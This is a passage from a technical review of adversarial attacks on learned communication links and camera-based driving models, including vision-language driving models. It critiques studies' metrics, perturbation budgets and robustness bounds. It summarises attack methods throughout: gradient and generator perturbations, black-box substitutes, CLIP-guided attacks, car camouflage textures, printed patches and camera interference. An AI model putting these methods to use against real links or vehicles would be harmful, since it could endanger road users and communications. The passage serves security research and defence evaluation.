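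A classifier trained only on clean digits does badly on noisy reconstructions, so they alternated between training the encoder and decoder, with the current classifier's loss in the penalty, and retraining the classifier on the decoder's output. With 40 symbols per image and no attack, the MSE was 0.026 when the noise was as strong as the signal (0 dB), 0.019 at 5 dB, and 0.016 when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise (10 dB). They ran the attacks at 5 dB.

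The source attack used FGSM, backpropagating the gradient through the classifier, decoder and encoder to the pixels. An untargeted attack of strength 0.3 cut the classifier's accuracy to 0.11, about the level of guessing among ten digits. The MSE was 0.09, which the paper describes as a small distortion. It concludes that the rebuilt images may look similar to the originals even though the classifier cannot identify them.

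The numbers don't support this. An MSE of 0.09 is nearly five times the error without an attack, and more than three times the error on the noisiest channel tested. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an all-black output has an MSE of about 0.11 on these digits, because most of each picture is black. A decoder that ignored the message and always output the average of all the digit images would have an MSE of about 0.07, lower than the 0.09 of the decoder under attack.

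The attack strength also accounts for an error of this size. A change of 0.3 to every pixel has a mean square of 0.3² = 0.09. A decoder that copied the altered picture perfectly would therefore have this error, and so might one that drew an unreadable smear. The MSE doesn't show whether the rebuilt digits are readable, and Sagduyu and colleagues did not ask people to read them. They showed that the attack makes the classifier fail, but not that the digits stay readable to people.

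Their figures for targeted attacks also favor the attacker. For each original digit, they used only the wrong digit that was easiest to reach, then averaged the results. An attacker who needs a particular wrong digit would do worse.

For the channel attack, the attacker backpropagates only through the classifier and decoder and adds the perturbation to the received signal. Sagduyu and colleagues included the right control, Gaussian noise of the same power. The calculated perturbation lowered accuracy a lot even when it was weak compared with the channel noise, whereas the Gaussian noise had to be much stronger than the channel noise to do so. This supports the noise condition for the channel attack. They report no such control for the attack on the image.

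In the combined attack, Sagduyu and colleagues altered the image with strength 0.1 and also transmitted a perturbation. Accuracy fell faster than under the channel attack alone, so the attacker needed less radio power to push it below a given level. The change to the image evidently still has an effect after passing through the encoder and channel. They say that the image attack amplifies the overall effect, but adding a second perturbation should do more damage even if the two effects only add up. Showing amplification would require comparing the combined loss of accuracy with the sum of the separate losses.

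*Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) still uses this design. It models four situations: no attack, an attack on the source, an attack on the channel, and both attacks at once. When both occur, it alternates between optimizing the source and channel perturbations, keeping each within its own budget.

A defence against one of these attacks may not help against the other. Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (*TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, 2026) attacked both the image and the channel in a simulated link for small colour photographs. Training one version of the link on images perturbed by up to 8 grey levels helped a lot against attacks on the image, but gave only limited protection against a channel attacker transmitting at a tenth of the sender's power. The channel attacker changes the code directly, and can produce codes that no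 slightly altered image would produce.

### Attacking one class without seeing the message

A radio attacker who tailors d to each message has almost no time to compute it. Nan, Li and colleagues avoid this problem in *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications* (2023) with SemAdv, a small neural network that generates perturbations from random numbers. The attacker needs a copy of the trained link to train the generator, but doesn't need to know anything about the message during the attack.

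SemAdv can also target one class, such as cars, with little effect on the others. Training rewards the generator when the receiver misclassifies a car and penalizes it when the receiver misclassifies anything else. A single perturbation can do this because the codes of different classes lie in different places. Shifting every code slightly in the same direction may move many car codes across a decision boundary but leave most ship codes on the correct side of theirs. Training also rewards the generator for varying its perturbations, so that they can't be detected by looking for one fixed pattern.

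Nan and colleagues tested the attack on a link with a fading channel and a signal ten times as strong as the noise. Accuracy on the chosen class fell by 17 points for the digit 2 in handwritten digits, 18 points for birds in the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 60 points for frogs in larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy on the other classes fell by less than 10 points, so the attack is selective, but only the ImageNet result is severe. If the receiver read nearly all the 2s correctly before the attack, it still read more than four in five correctly during it.

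In another test, they trained the generator to make the receiver read every message as a single chosen class. The success rate reached 100% on both digits and CIFAR-10 within the range of powers they tried. The attacker can choose the class but can't vary it between messages, and a receiver that reports a dog in every picture would soon arouse suspicion.

In Nan and colleagues' selective attack, the perturbation's power was 4 dB below the signal's, or about 40% of it, while the noise power was 10% of the signal's. The perturbation therefore raised the total unwanted power fivefold, or by 7 dB. Nan and colleagues describe it as imperceptible because it resembles natural noise, but a receiver that monitors its noise level would detect the increase, though the power alone wouldn't distinguish an attack from ordinary interference nearby.

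The rebuilt images are better evidence of stealth. On digits, ordinary jamming lowered the PSNR by about 20%, PGD by 25% and an older attack called PGM by 50%, whereas SemAdv lowered it only slightly. In one example picture, a bird was still recognisable after the SemAdv attack. This is closer to a real change of meaning than an unreadable picture is, but the classifier makes the error, and a person at the receiver would still see a bird.

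In the same paper, Nan and colleagues propose a defence called SemMixed. They first train the link normally, then continue training with alternate batches of clean and attacked messages. For each attacked batch, they randomly choose SemAdv or PGM, and they vary the class that SemAdv attacks. After this training, average accuracy under attack was close to 100% on digits and about 5 points below its normal level on CIFAR-10. When they trained on only one of the attacks, the other could still lower the PSNR.

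SemMixed was tested against the two kinds of attack used in its training. A real attacker could obtain the hardened link and train a new generator against it, but Nan and colleagues do not describe testing this. Other defences, such as masked codebooks, instead change how the encoder represents the message.

### Attacking without the model's weights

*Boosting Physical Layer Black-Box Attacks with Semantic Adversaries in Semantic Communications* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from a partly overlapping team, presents SemBLK, which does not require the attacker to have a copy of the link. The attacker trains a substitute encoder by sending a limited number of queries to the real system and observing its outputs. The researchers used 1,000 photographs for this and generated another 9,000. With the substitute in place of the real encoder, the link's accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.82 normally.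 They then trained a perturbation generator on the substitute.

| Attack | Accuracy, image altered | Accuracy, radio signal altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| FGSM | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| PGD | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| ATN (a network trained to alter inputs) | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| SemBLK | 0.09 | 0.49 |

All four attacks did far more damage when applied to the image than to the radio signal. But Li and colleagues consider attacking the signal more realistic, because an attacker can rarely control what the sender encodes. They don't give a common perturbation budget for the two, so the table doesn't show that the image is inherently more vulnerable.

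SemBLK's lead on the channel is also less impressive than it looks. PGD is normally stronger than FGSM but did less damage here, which suggests that it was poorly tuned or used less of its budget. The comparison has no baseline of random noise at the same power, so some of the 33-point drop in accuracy under SemBLK may be the effect of any added interference.

To train the substitute, the attacker must still be able to query the link and learn how the receiver classifies the results. The generator also takes the transmitted signal as input, so unlike SemAdv, it must receive each message and respond while the message is still in transit.

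### Attacking the layers inside a text transmitter

An attacker inside a text transmitter can change the numbers that represent each word by any amount, without editing any visible characters. The altered numbers usually don't correspond to any word, so no typed sentence could produce them.

*Where to Defend?* (Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks at three points in DeepSC, the Transformer-based text link. The embedding layer turns each word or other token into 128 numbers. The semantic encoder turns these into another 128 numbers that also depend on the rest of the sentence. The channel encoder then compresses them to 16 numbers for transmission. The attacker has the model's weights and may change each number by up to 0.3 at one of the three points.

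Slim and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. One is an insider or a compromised device, for example tampered firmware between two stages. The other downloads a publicly released model and computes the perturbation in advance, but still needs compromised software in the transmitter to insert it. Neither attacks the radio channel, which adds ordinary noise.

On sentences from the European Parliament, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 dB, the BLEU score was close to 1 without an attack. It fell to about 0.71 when the attack was on the embedding output, 0.10 when it was on the encoder output and 0.96 when it was on the channel-encoder output. The main measure was BLEU-1, which counts only single words. By this measure "the road ahead is closed" scores 0.8 against "the road ahead is clear", so even 0.96 doesn't rule out a dangerous error in a long sentence. At 0.10, hardly any of the words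 survive. The attack was untargeted, and a result like this is closer to sabotage than to a believable false message.

To predict where an attack will do most damage, Slim and colleagues calculate

s = ε‖∇L‖₁,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers at one point in the transmitter, and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. This is the most that the loss could rise if the network were linear. For a gradient of (0.3, −0.02, 1.1) and a budget of 0.3, it is 0.3 × 1.42 = 0.43. It takes one gradient calculation on clean sentences and no attack.

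The measure correctly ranked the three points from most to least vulnerable: the encoder output, the embedding output, and the channel-encoder output. However, a random ranking would be correct one time in six, and Slim and colleagues show the match for only one trained model. The result is promising for a diagnostic that needs little computation, but it does not yet establish a reliable rule.

### Defences that help at one point and hurt at another

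Earlier work, including *A Robust Deep Learning Enabled Semantic Communication System for Text* (2022), used adversarial training to protect text links. Slim and colleagues asked whether training at one point also protects the others. The table gives approximate BLEU scores on the European Parliament sentences. Some of the scores are calculated from the gains and losses they report.

| Training against attacks on | No attack | Attack on embedding output | Attack on encoder output |
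|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Embedding output | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Encoder output | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

Training at the embedding output helped against attacks at both points, and it protected the encoder output better than training at the encoder output did. Training at the encoder output made the link much more vulnerable to attacks on the embedding. On transcripts from the British Parliament, this training lowered the score under an embedding attack by 0.587. Training at both points kept most of the benefit and avoided much of this harm. On a fading channel, the gains and losses were much smaller.

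One possible reason for the harm is that the encoder can reduce the effect of a fixed change of 0.3 to its output by making the output values larger. This may also amplify any perturbation that arrives from the embedding layer. Slim and colleagues leave explanations based on amplification for future work.

The scores under attack may also be too high, because a longer PGD search with smaller steps might find more damaging perturbations. Each step of the PGD attack could move a number by 1, more than three times the budget, so every step pushed the numbers to the ends of their allowed range. With only a few such steps, the attack jumped between extreme perturbations and couldn't refine them.

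The results were completely different when the receiver had to classify the sentence as positive or negative instead of rebuilding it. Three of the four defences produced a classifier that gave almost every sentence the same answer, with an accuracy of about 0.49 to 0.50 before any attack, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the undefended system. No perturbation can change such a classifier's answer, but this robustness is useless because the answer hardly depends on the sentence.

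To confirm the collapse, Slim and colleagues compared the average encoder outputs for positive and negative sentences. In working systems, the squared distance between the averages was 1.6 to 3.4 times the spread within the two groups. In the collapsed systems it was less than a thousandth of the spread, so the encoder had almost stopped separating the two kinds of sentence.

Only training at the channel-encoder output left a working classifier, and it didn't make the system safer. Under an attack on the embedding, this classifier scored 5 to 11 points lower than the undefended one on film reviews and about 31 points lower on Yelp reviews. Attacks on the encoder output, which were severely damaging when the receiver rebuilt the text, hardly lowered classification accuracy. The weakest point of a transmitter therefore depends on what the receiver does with the code.

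### Whether one budget fits every layer

Slim and colleagues allow a change of up to 0.3 per number at each point, so the perturbation can be larger where each token has more numbers. At the first two points, a token has 128 numbers and its perturbation can have a length of up to 0.3 × √128 = 3.4. At the third point, a token has 16 numbers and the maximum length is 0.3 × √16 = 1.2. The attacker therefore gets eight times as much energy per token at the first two points as at the third.

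The typical size of the values matters too. If an engineer multiplies the encoder's output by ten and divides the weights that read it by ten, the link works exactly as before, but a change of 0.3 in that output now has only the effect that a change of 0.03 had before. The encoder output would therefore look much safer. The gradient would shrink by the same factor, so the predictor would still agree with the attack results. That agreement therefore doesn't show that the budgets are comparable.

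At the channel-encoder output, the size of the numbers is known because the transmitter scales them to an average power of 1. If the attacker adds the perturbation after this scaling, its power is at most 0.3² = 0.09. Channel noise at 9 dB has a power of about 0.13, and the link was trained with noise between 5 and 10 dB. The attack that left BLEU at 0.96 would then have been weaker than the noise used in training. The compression to 16 numbers may protect the link, as Slim and colleagues suggest, but the small perturbation budget could explain some of the result.

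*Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) studies image classifiers whose first layers run on a phone and whose remaining layers run on a server. On VGG16, PGD with a budget of 0.003 fooled the classifier on 98.8% of images when applied to the pixels, 50.3% when applied after the first block of layers, 22.3% after the third and 6.5% after the last. With a budget of 0.015, the figures at the same four points were 99.9%, 98.5%, 93.5% and 35.2%.

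They conclude that deeper layers are more robust, but their proof assumes that the perturbations at both depths destroy the same amount of information, while in the experiment they gave the perturbations the same numerical size. They point out that the values inside a network, unlike pixel values, have no natural limits. Slim and colleagues' text link is a counterexample to any general rule based on numerical size, since its encoder output was far more vulnerable than the preceding embedding output.

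A fairer comparison would set the budget at each layer as a fraction of the typical size of the values there, and repeat the test for several fractions. On the radio channel, the attacker's transmit power is a more natural measure, but a change in a camera's memory has no comparable measure.

### Whether an attacker inside the transmitter needs subtlety

A limit on the size of d makes sense for a picture that people will look at, or for a radio signal that uses power and might reveal the attacker. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues defend using this limit for hidden layers as well, arguing that it represents a worst case. But the attacker they describe can intercept and rewrite everything the phone sends to the server, so the worst case is that the attacker replaces the whole code.

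Replacing the code is also much simpler. To hide an intruder from the security centre, an attacker inside the camera can encode an old picture of the empty gate and send that code instead. The attacker needs no gradients, search or knowledge of the decoder, and the receiver rebuilds a flawless picture. A dishonest car that shares feature maps with other cars could do the same.

An insider might still need a small perturbation if the malicious software can disturb the numbers slightly but not rewrite them. The same might be true if another program compares the code with the picture, or each code with the one before, and raises an alarm at a large difference. Slim and colleagues do not model such a check, so their experiments show more about which layers are sensitive than about what an insider would do.

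Adversarial training at the receiver can't protect against a replaced code, because the replacement is the correct code for a different message. A digital signature doesn't help either if the camera signs the code after the attacker has replaced it.

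## Whether semantic links are more fragile than conventional ones

Many researchers assume that semantic links are easier to attack than the radio links in use today. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Semantic links rely on deep neural networks.
2. Small calculated perturbations can make deep neural networks fail.
3. Conventional links use error-correcting codes with proven guarantees.
4. Therefore, semantic links are more fragile than conventional ones.

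The survey *Secure Digital Semantic Communications* (2025) makes the first half of this argument by listing the threats that semantic links inherit from their trained models. Zhang and colleagues call the argument's conclusion the "prevailing belief" in the field and say that nobody had tested it rigorously.

The premises are broadly true, but they don't establish that semantic links are more fragile. The guarantees for error-correcting codes cover random noise, and an attacker's perturbation is not random. The evidence against neural networks comes mostly from models trained on clean inputs, whereas a DeepJSCC decoder is trained on noisy codes. Supporting the comparison would also take a well-designed attack on each kind of link. Sagduyu et al. and Nan et al. showed that a semantic link can fail, but they did not show that a conventional link would have held up.

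### Comparisons that favoured conventional links

*Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2019) compares a small learned link with a conventional one. The learned link sends one of 16 messages, or four bits, in seven radio symbols. Without an attack, this type of link makes about as many errors as the Hamming (7,4) code, which adds three check bits to every four data bits. The attacker computed a perturbation on a different learned link and sent it with a quarter of the signal's power and a random delay.

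The learned link made more errors under this perturbation than under random noise of the same power. The conventional link made about the same number under both, and fewer than the learned link. *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) repeats the finding as a general fact about autoencoder links. But the perturbation was designed for learned links and was little more than noise to the conventional link's Hamming decoder. The experiment doesn't show what an attack designed for the Hamming code would have done.

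*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026), which tests neural networks that decode conventional error-correcting codes, leaves the same gap. On one LDPC code, at the highest signal-to-noise ratio tested, a neural decoder called ECCT normally got one block in 11,000 wrong. PGD raised this to one in 17. The same perturbations raised a standard decoder's error rate only from one in 15,000 to one in 10,000, but the researchers had again computed them on the neural decoder.

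The perturbation budget that Lei and colleagues state is also doubtful. They give it as a thousandth of the signal, but random noise of that size tripled ECCT's error rate, and noise that weak should hardly affect any decoder.

These neural decoders were trained on noisy signals, so such training doesn't always make a decoder robust. However, they output bits, and because a bit can only be 0 or 1, a small change in the received signal must sometimes flip one. An image decoder can change its output gradually, and Zhang and colleagues' argument depends on this.

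### How training through noise could help

The argument uses the decoder's Lipschitz constant, G. If the received signal changes by a length of 1, the rebuilt image changes by at most G. Channel noise therefore causes less error in the image when G is small, and Zhang and colleagues argue that training through noise pushes the decoder towards a small G. An attacker on the channel then also needs more power:

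ρ* ≥ (√D*/G − √(Ns²))²

Here ρ* is the smallest attack power, summed over all transmitted symbols, that raises the distortion to D*. The distortion is the squared error summed over all pixel values. N is the number of symbols and s² is the noise power per symbol, so Ns² is the total noise power.

Suppose D* = 36 and Ns² = 4. With G = 2, the attacker needs a power of at least (6/2 − 2)² = 1. With G = 1, the attacker needs at least (6 − 2)² = 16. Halving G, which makes the decoder twice as smooth, therefore raises the minimum power sixteenfold.

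The formula is informative only when √D*/G is larger than √(Ns²). At G = 3, both terms equal 2 and the bound is zero, because the noise alone might cause the target distortion. For a rougher decoder with G = 6, the formula gives (1 − 2)² = 1, which would wrongly imply that this decoder is as well protected as one with G = 2. The bound should be zero for all G ≥ 3.

Zhang and colleagues' first-order proof treats the decoder as linear near the received signal, which works for small perturbations but may not for large ones. The triangle inequality gives the same kind of bound without this approximation, provided that G holds for all signals.

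A more serious problem is that the proof drops the compression error, which remains even on a noiseless channel because the code is smaller than the image. If this error is C, the bound becomes

ρ* ≥ ((√D* − √C)/G − √(Ns²))²,

again only while the expression inside the outer brackets is positive. With C = 4 in the example, the minimum power falls from 16 to 4 for G = 1, and from 1 to 0 for G = 2.

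It is also unclear how far training through noise lowers G. Random noise spreads over all the directions in which the signal can change, so training penalises the decoder's average stretch, whereas G is the largest stretch. A decoder that stretches each of 768 input directions by 1 has roughly the same error under random noise as one that stretches a single direction by about 20 and the rest by 0.7. An attacker who knows the direction that is stretched most needs about 400 times less power against the second decoder. Zhang and colleagues don't report G for their trained decoders.

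Steep directions seem to remain after training. In simulations by Fallahreyhani and colleagues, a calculated radio signal generally did more damage than random jamming of equal power. They attribute this to the calculated signal being aligned with vulnerable directions.

Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the power needed to attack a conventional link. With enough added random noise, the channel can no longer carry the information needed for a picture of the required quality. They conclude that the semantic link is more robust than the conventional one whenever the lower bound on the power needed to attack it exceeds this upper bound.

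But the limit comes from Shannon's theory, which applies to every link, including semantic ones. The same random noise would push a DeepJSCC link to the target distortion, so a correct lower bound for DeepJSCC cannot exceed the limit. The theorem therefore can't show that semantic links are more robust, and that claim depends on the experiments.

### Attacking an error-correcting code

An LDPC code protects a message with parity checks, each of which requires a group of bits to contain an even number of ones. The receiver first estimates how likely each bit is to be 0 or 1. Belief propagation then passes these estimates back and forth between the bits and the checks until every check is satisfied or the decoder reaches its iteration limit. This can go wrong when two bits share two checks, because evidence about one bit can travel through the other and return as if it were new.

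Zhang and colleagues use these weaknesses to choose where to attack. They give each bit a vulnerability score based only on the structure of the code. A bit scores highly if it belongs to many short loops, shares checks with many other bits, or is only weakly constrained by its checks. They then push each received symbol towards the point where its bits become ambiguous, giving the most vulnerable bits ten times the usual weight. They recalculate the direction after each step and stop when decoding fails.

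They describe the behaviour of such codes under targeted attacks as almost entirely unexplored. That is fair for deliberate attacks, but coding theorists had long searched for the noise patterns that most easily defeat a decoder, and an attacker who wants to save power would look for much the same patterns. These patterns, called instantons, cause most of the remaining errors when the signal is strong. Chertkov and Stepanov describe a general method for finding them in *Searching for low weight pseudo-codewords*. As *Instanton-based Techniques for Analysis and Reduction of Error Floors of LDPC Codes* (2009) explains, an instanton lies on the border between correct decoding and failure, so a slight shift determines which occurs.

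The attack on DeepJSCC is simpler because the whole decoder is differentiable. It is a form of PGD without a fixed budget, and it stops when the squared error reaches D*.

### The experiments behind the 14 to 16 times figure

Zhang and colleagues compared semantic and conventional links on two tasks. The first was sending 32 × 32 colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The second was antenna feedback, in which a phone reports radio conditions so that a base station with 32 antennas can aim its signal. For the photographs, the conventional link compressed each one with the BPG image format and protected it with an LDPC error-correcting code.

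| | Images | Antenna feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 12 dB | 10 dB |
| Target set for the attacker | PSNR of 15 dB | Error energy 16 dB below the signal's |
| Power needed, conventional link | 0.0075 | 0.031 |
| Power needed, semantic link | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Reported ratio | 14 | 16 |

These figures are for the strongest attack on each link. A method that learned by trial and error where to add random noise needed about three times as much power against the conventional image link as the attack on vulnerable bits. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard search for small perturbations, needed more power against the semantic link than the gradient attack.

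If the figures are averages per symbol, as their size suggests, the sender's power is 1 and the noise power in the image test is 0.063. The attacker then needs a signal with about an eighth of the noise power to defeat the conventional link, but 1.7 times that power to spoil the semantic one. The semantic link was more robust at every signal-to-noise ratio tested, though the gap varied.

The figure of 14 comes from a lightly protected conventional link. Its code had only one check bit for every five data bits, and targeting the vulnerable bits helped the attacker most at high code rates like this one. It was also a regular code, with every bit in the same number of checks, whereas 5G uses irregular codes. A link with more check bits might narrow the gap.

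The comparison also depends on how much distortion the attacker must cause. A PSNR of 15 dB is a severe target, with a typical error of about 45 grey levels. A milder target takes less power on a semantic link, which gets worse gradually, but makes little difference on a conventional link, which fails abruptly. In the worked example with G = 1, lowering the target D* from 36 to 16 cuts the minimum power from 16 to 4.

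The antenna feedback results are some evidence that the severe target doesn't explain the whole gap. The target error there was only 2.5% of the signal's energy, and attacking the semantic link still took 16 times as much power as attacking the conventional one. But the comparison requires equal bandwidth, which the two feedback links don't seem to have had. The conventional link sent 256 coefficients at 8 bits each, or 2,048 bits before error correction. The semantic link used 256 symbols, which would carry only 512 bits with QPSK, the modulation used in the image test.

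Finally, each power in the table is only what a particular attack needed, and a better attack might need less. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), for example, studies receivers in which a neural network processes the radio signal and an LDPC decoder corrects the errors. Ordinary gradient attacks through the whole receiver did little more damage than random noise, because the gradient shrank more than ten-thousandfold over ten rounds of LDPC decoding. Attacks of the same power using losses that avoided this problem raised the block error rate by a factor of 10 to 10,000.

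### Damaged pictures and changed meanings

Zhang and colleagues measure squared error, which is a poor guide to meaning. Brightening a whole picture by 45 grey levels gives a PSNR of 15 dB, but a stop sign in it is still a stop sign. If the sign fills 1% of the picture and the attacker turns it into a different sign by changing its pixels by half the brightness range, the MSE is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or a PSNR of 26 dB. This attack changes the sign's meaning but is far from the 15 dB target. The experiments don't show how much power such a change would take.

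The two links also fail in different ways. When an LDPC decoder fails, the receiver can detect the loss and request the message again. An attacker who keeps causing such failures can block the link but does not plant a false message. A DeepJSCC decoder always outputs an image, and the basic design has no way to flag a wrong one. *Toward Reliable Semantic Communication* (2026) discusses adding check codes and retransmission to semantic links, which would let their receivers detect failures in a similar way.

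*Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (Xi and Zhu, 2025) describes an attacker who intercepts the code on its way to the receiver and replaces it. Adding random noise to the code only blurs the rebuilt picture, so the attacker alters the code with an image-generating model, or by following gradients through the shared decoder, until it decodes to a chosen meaning, such as a tiger instead of a cat. The altered codes are statistically similar to genuine ones.

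A smooth decoder does not protect against a replaced message. A conventional link can detect the replacement with a digital signature, because the receiver recovers the exact bits that the sender signed. In an analogue DeepJSCC link, noise changes every transmitted number, so an ordinary signature over those numbers would fail even without an attack.

### When the code is already wrong

The bound covers only attacks on the channel. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign so that the encoder gives it the code of a speed-limit sign. The decoder then receives a valid speed-limit code plus noise. With G = 1 and a total noise power of 4, the noise moves the output by at most about 2. If the two pictures are 6 apart and the decoder rebuilds the speed-limit sign well, the output stays at least about 4 away from the stop sign. A smoother decoder would reduce the effect of the noise,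 but this would only bring the output closer to the speed-limit sign.

A small G doesn't prevent the encoder from amplifying the change to the photograph. A smooth decoder needs well-separated codes to rebuild different pictures, so the encoder has to spread them further apart. With G = 0.5, the codes of two accurately rebuilt pictures must be at least twice as far apart as the pictures.

In simulations that support this distinction, Fallahreyhani and colleagues altered images by up to 8 grey levels before encoding. An undefended DeepJSCC link remained vulnerable even when the radio signal was fairly strong. Their best defence raised a classifier's accuracy on the rebuilt images by up to 38 percentage points, so the attack on the undefended link had removed much of the images' meaning as well as reducing their quality.

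A conventional link, by contrast, would compress the same altered photograph, correct any bit errors and rebuild a stop sign with a faint pattern on it. A person at the receiving end would see the stop sign, but a neural network there could still misread it if the pattern survived compression and also worked on that network. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) focuses on threats of this kind, which remain even when encryption, authentication and error correction all work properly.

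### Later work

Zhang and colleagues' result has not settled the dispute. In October 2026, Fallahreyhani and colleagues cited it when distinguishing inherent robustness to random noise from explicit protection against adaptive attackers. In September, Slim and colleagues still described semantic links based on deep learning as vulnerable. Neither paper repeated the comparison with a conventional link.

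The result may also not carry over to text, where the receiver must choose between separate words. *SignDeepSC* (Alhaj, Tajeddine and Sarieddeen, 2026) tests an attack on the transmitted signal of a text link over a fading channel at 12 dB. Its defence sends a compact summary of the sentence over a separate, protected channel. This defence beat all the baselines but still scored only 0.237 on BLEU and 0.646 on sentence similarity. The attack was strong, with the perturbation capped at 0.7, and the baselines were other semantic designs.

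In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (November 2026), Ho, Lang and colleagues attack learned links using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most damaging signals found so far. The attacks substantially reduced the links' reliability. This confirms that training through noise leaves such links open to attack, but it is little evidence of whether a conventional link would do better against an attacker who had studied its code just as closely.

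## Camera-based driving models

A camera-based driving model encodes video from a car's cameras and uses the encoding to choose a path or a steering command. Older designs have separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a route. Newer end-to-end designs train all of these functions together. Some are vision-language models, which can also describe the scene and explain their choices in words. Attack studies repeatedly use the research models Dolphins and DriveLM, which answer questions about driving scenes, and LMDrive, which drives a car in the CARLA simulator.

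An attack on such a model endangers people on real roads only if all of these are true:

1. The attacker can get the perturbation in front of the camera or into its signal.
2. The perturbation still works as distance, angle, light and motion change.
3. It changes the encoded scene in enough frames.
4. The planner acts on the error.
5. No other sensor, software check or driver corrects the mistake in time.

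Suppose a chain has five statements, and each holds 80% of the time when the ones before it hold. The whole chain then holds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so a high success rate at one step is a poor measure of the risk on the road.

### Getting the perturbation to the model

An attacker who alters each pixel separately must do so after the camera has taken the picture, which requires breaking into the car's software or its camera connection. Most attacks on vision-language driving models assume this access. Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented ADvLM in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) and described it as the first attack designed for these models. In its main tests, the attacker has the model's weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues followed with CAD, which doesn't need the weights, in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models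 for Autonomous Driving* (2025). CAD uses CLIP as a substitute for the driving model and moves CLIP's code for each camera picture towards its code for a sentence describing a false traffic situation.

The threat model in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker gradients from the driving model's Transformer backbone, which in practice means having a copy of the backbone. The paper therefore understates the access required when it says that the attacker only needs to know that the model contains a Transformer. That broader claim depends on how well the altered images transfer to other models.

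ADvLM and CAD both let each pixel value change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 grey levels. That is more than three times the common cap of 8 grey levels, so these perturbations are probably visible. Visibility may not matter, since nobody normally looks at the picture between the camera and the model. But an attacker who can rewrite the camera's signal, like one inside a radio transmitter, has little need to keep the perturbation small, because they can replace the whole picture.

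Physical attacks need no access to the car. An attacker can stick a printed patch on a traffic sign, take over a roadside billboard, or cover another vehicle in a camouflage pattern. People can see all of these, so they meet only the weak version of the reading condition.

Electromagnetic interference acts on the camera's circuits from outside. Liao, Yan and colleagues explain in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* that an injected signal makes the camera lose rows of the image, leaving strips of false colour across it. In earlier work they cite, a device as small as a credit card, placed close to the camera, did this while the car was running. More power produces more strips, but the attacker doesn't search for a pattern that conveys a chosen meaning, so the method is closer to jamming than to an evasion attack.

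### Distance, angle, light and motion

An attacker who can alter the camera images digitally can compute a new perturbation for each frame or reuse one designed for a whole sequence. A printed pattern has to work in every frame without adjustment, even as an object such as a stop sign grows larger and shifts to the side in the image. It also covers only part of the image, so it usually needs strong contrasts, which make it visible.

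*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a texture that covers the whole surface of a car. The texture changes the codes from the vision encoder, and from the layer that connects the encoder to the language model, so that they move away from their normal values. The researchers tested it on Dolphins with simulated pictures, mainly as a white-box attack. It succeeded in 78% of planning tasks, 56% of prediction tasks and 28% of perception tasks, an average of 54%. A random texture never succeeded by the same measure, which is good evidence that the particular pattern matters.

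Kong and colleagues report an average of only 7% for a digital attack on the same kind of codes, although its three separate rates of 4%, 2% and 8% average 4.7%. They conclude that patterns on important objects mislead the model more than faint noise spread over the picture. But the noise had a perturbation budget, while the texture could change the car's surface by any amount, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the change is.

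The texture's success rate also fell with distance, from 78% at 5 metres to 56% at 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds. The success rate fell at lower camera angles too, and the tests went no lower than 22.5 degrees. If that angle is measured from level, a camera 10 metres away would be about 4 metres above the target car. A windscreen camera has a much flatter view, so the tests leave out the angle that matters most on the road.

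Electromagnetic interference doesn't depend on the viewing angle, and lighting made little difference to its effect in a simulation by Liao and colleagues. They simulated the interference by adding coloured strips to about three quarters of 10,000 road photographs, then ran three models that detect objects and mark the drivable part of the road. On a scale where 1 is perfect, severe interference cut the object detection score of one model, YOLOP, from 0.783 to 0.289 by day and from 0.745 to 0.264 at night. Its score for the drivable area fell much less, from 0.917 to 0.801 by day. A car using the model might therefore still detect the road but miss the vehicles on it.

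Liao and colleagues checked the simulation against real interference on 100 photographs and found no significant difference in how much the two impaired detection. This supports the simulation but does not prove that it is equivalent to real interference. The study did not test driving.

The CAD paper reports a physical test, but with small robots on a purpose-built track. Dolphins gave the robots high-level commands, and a language model converted them into wheel speeds and steering angles. The researchers put printed patches on a model stop sign and on another robot in the road. The patches had no perturbation budget and were clearly visible. They reduced the number of runs completed without a collision from 13 of 18 to 2 of 18.

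The drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it shows that a pattern designed on a computer can still work when it is printed and seen by a real camera on a moving vehicle. But the experiment compared patched objects with unpatched ones, not with objects carrying random patches of the same size, so some of the failures may have come from covering part of the object. The robots also failed more than a quarter of their runs before any attack, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a road vehicle.

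### How long the error lasts

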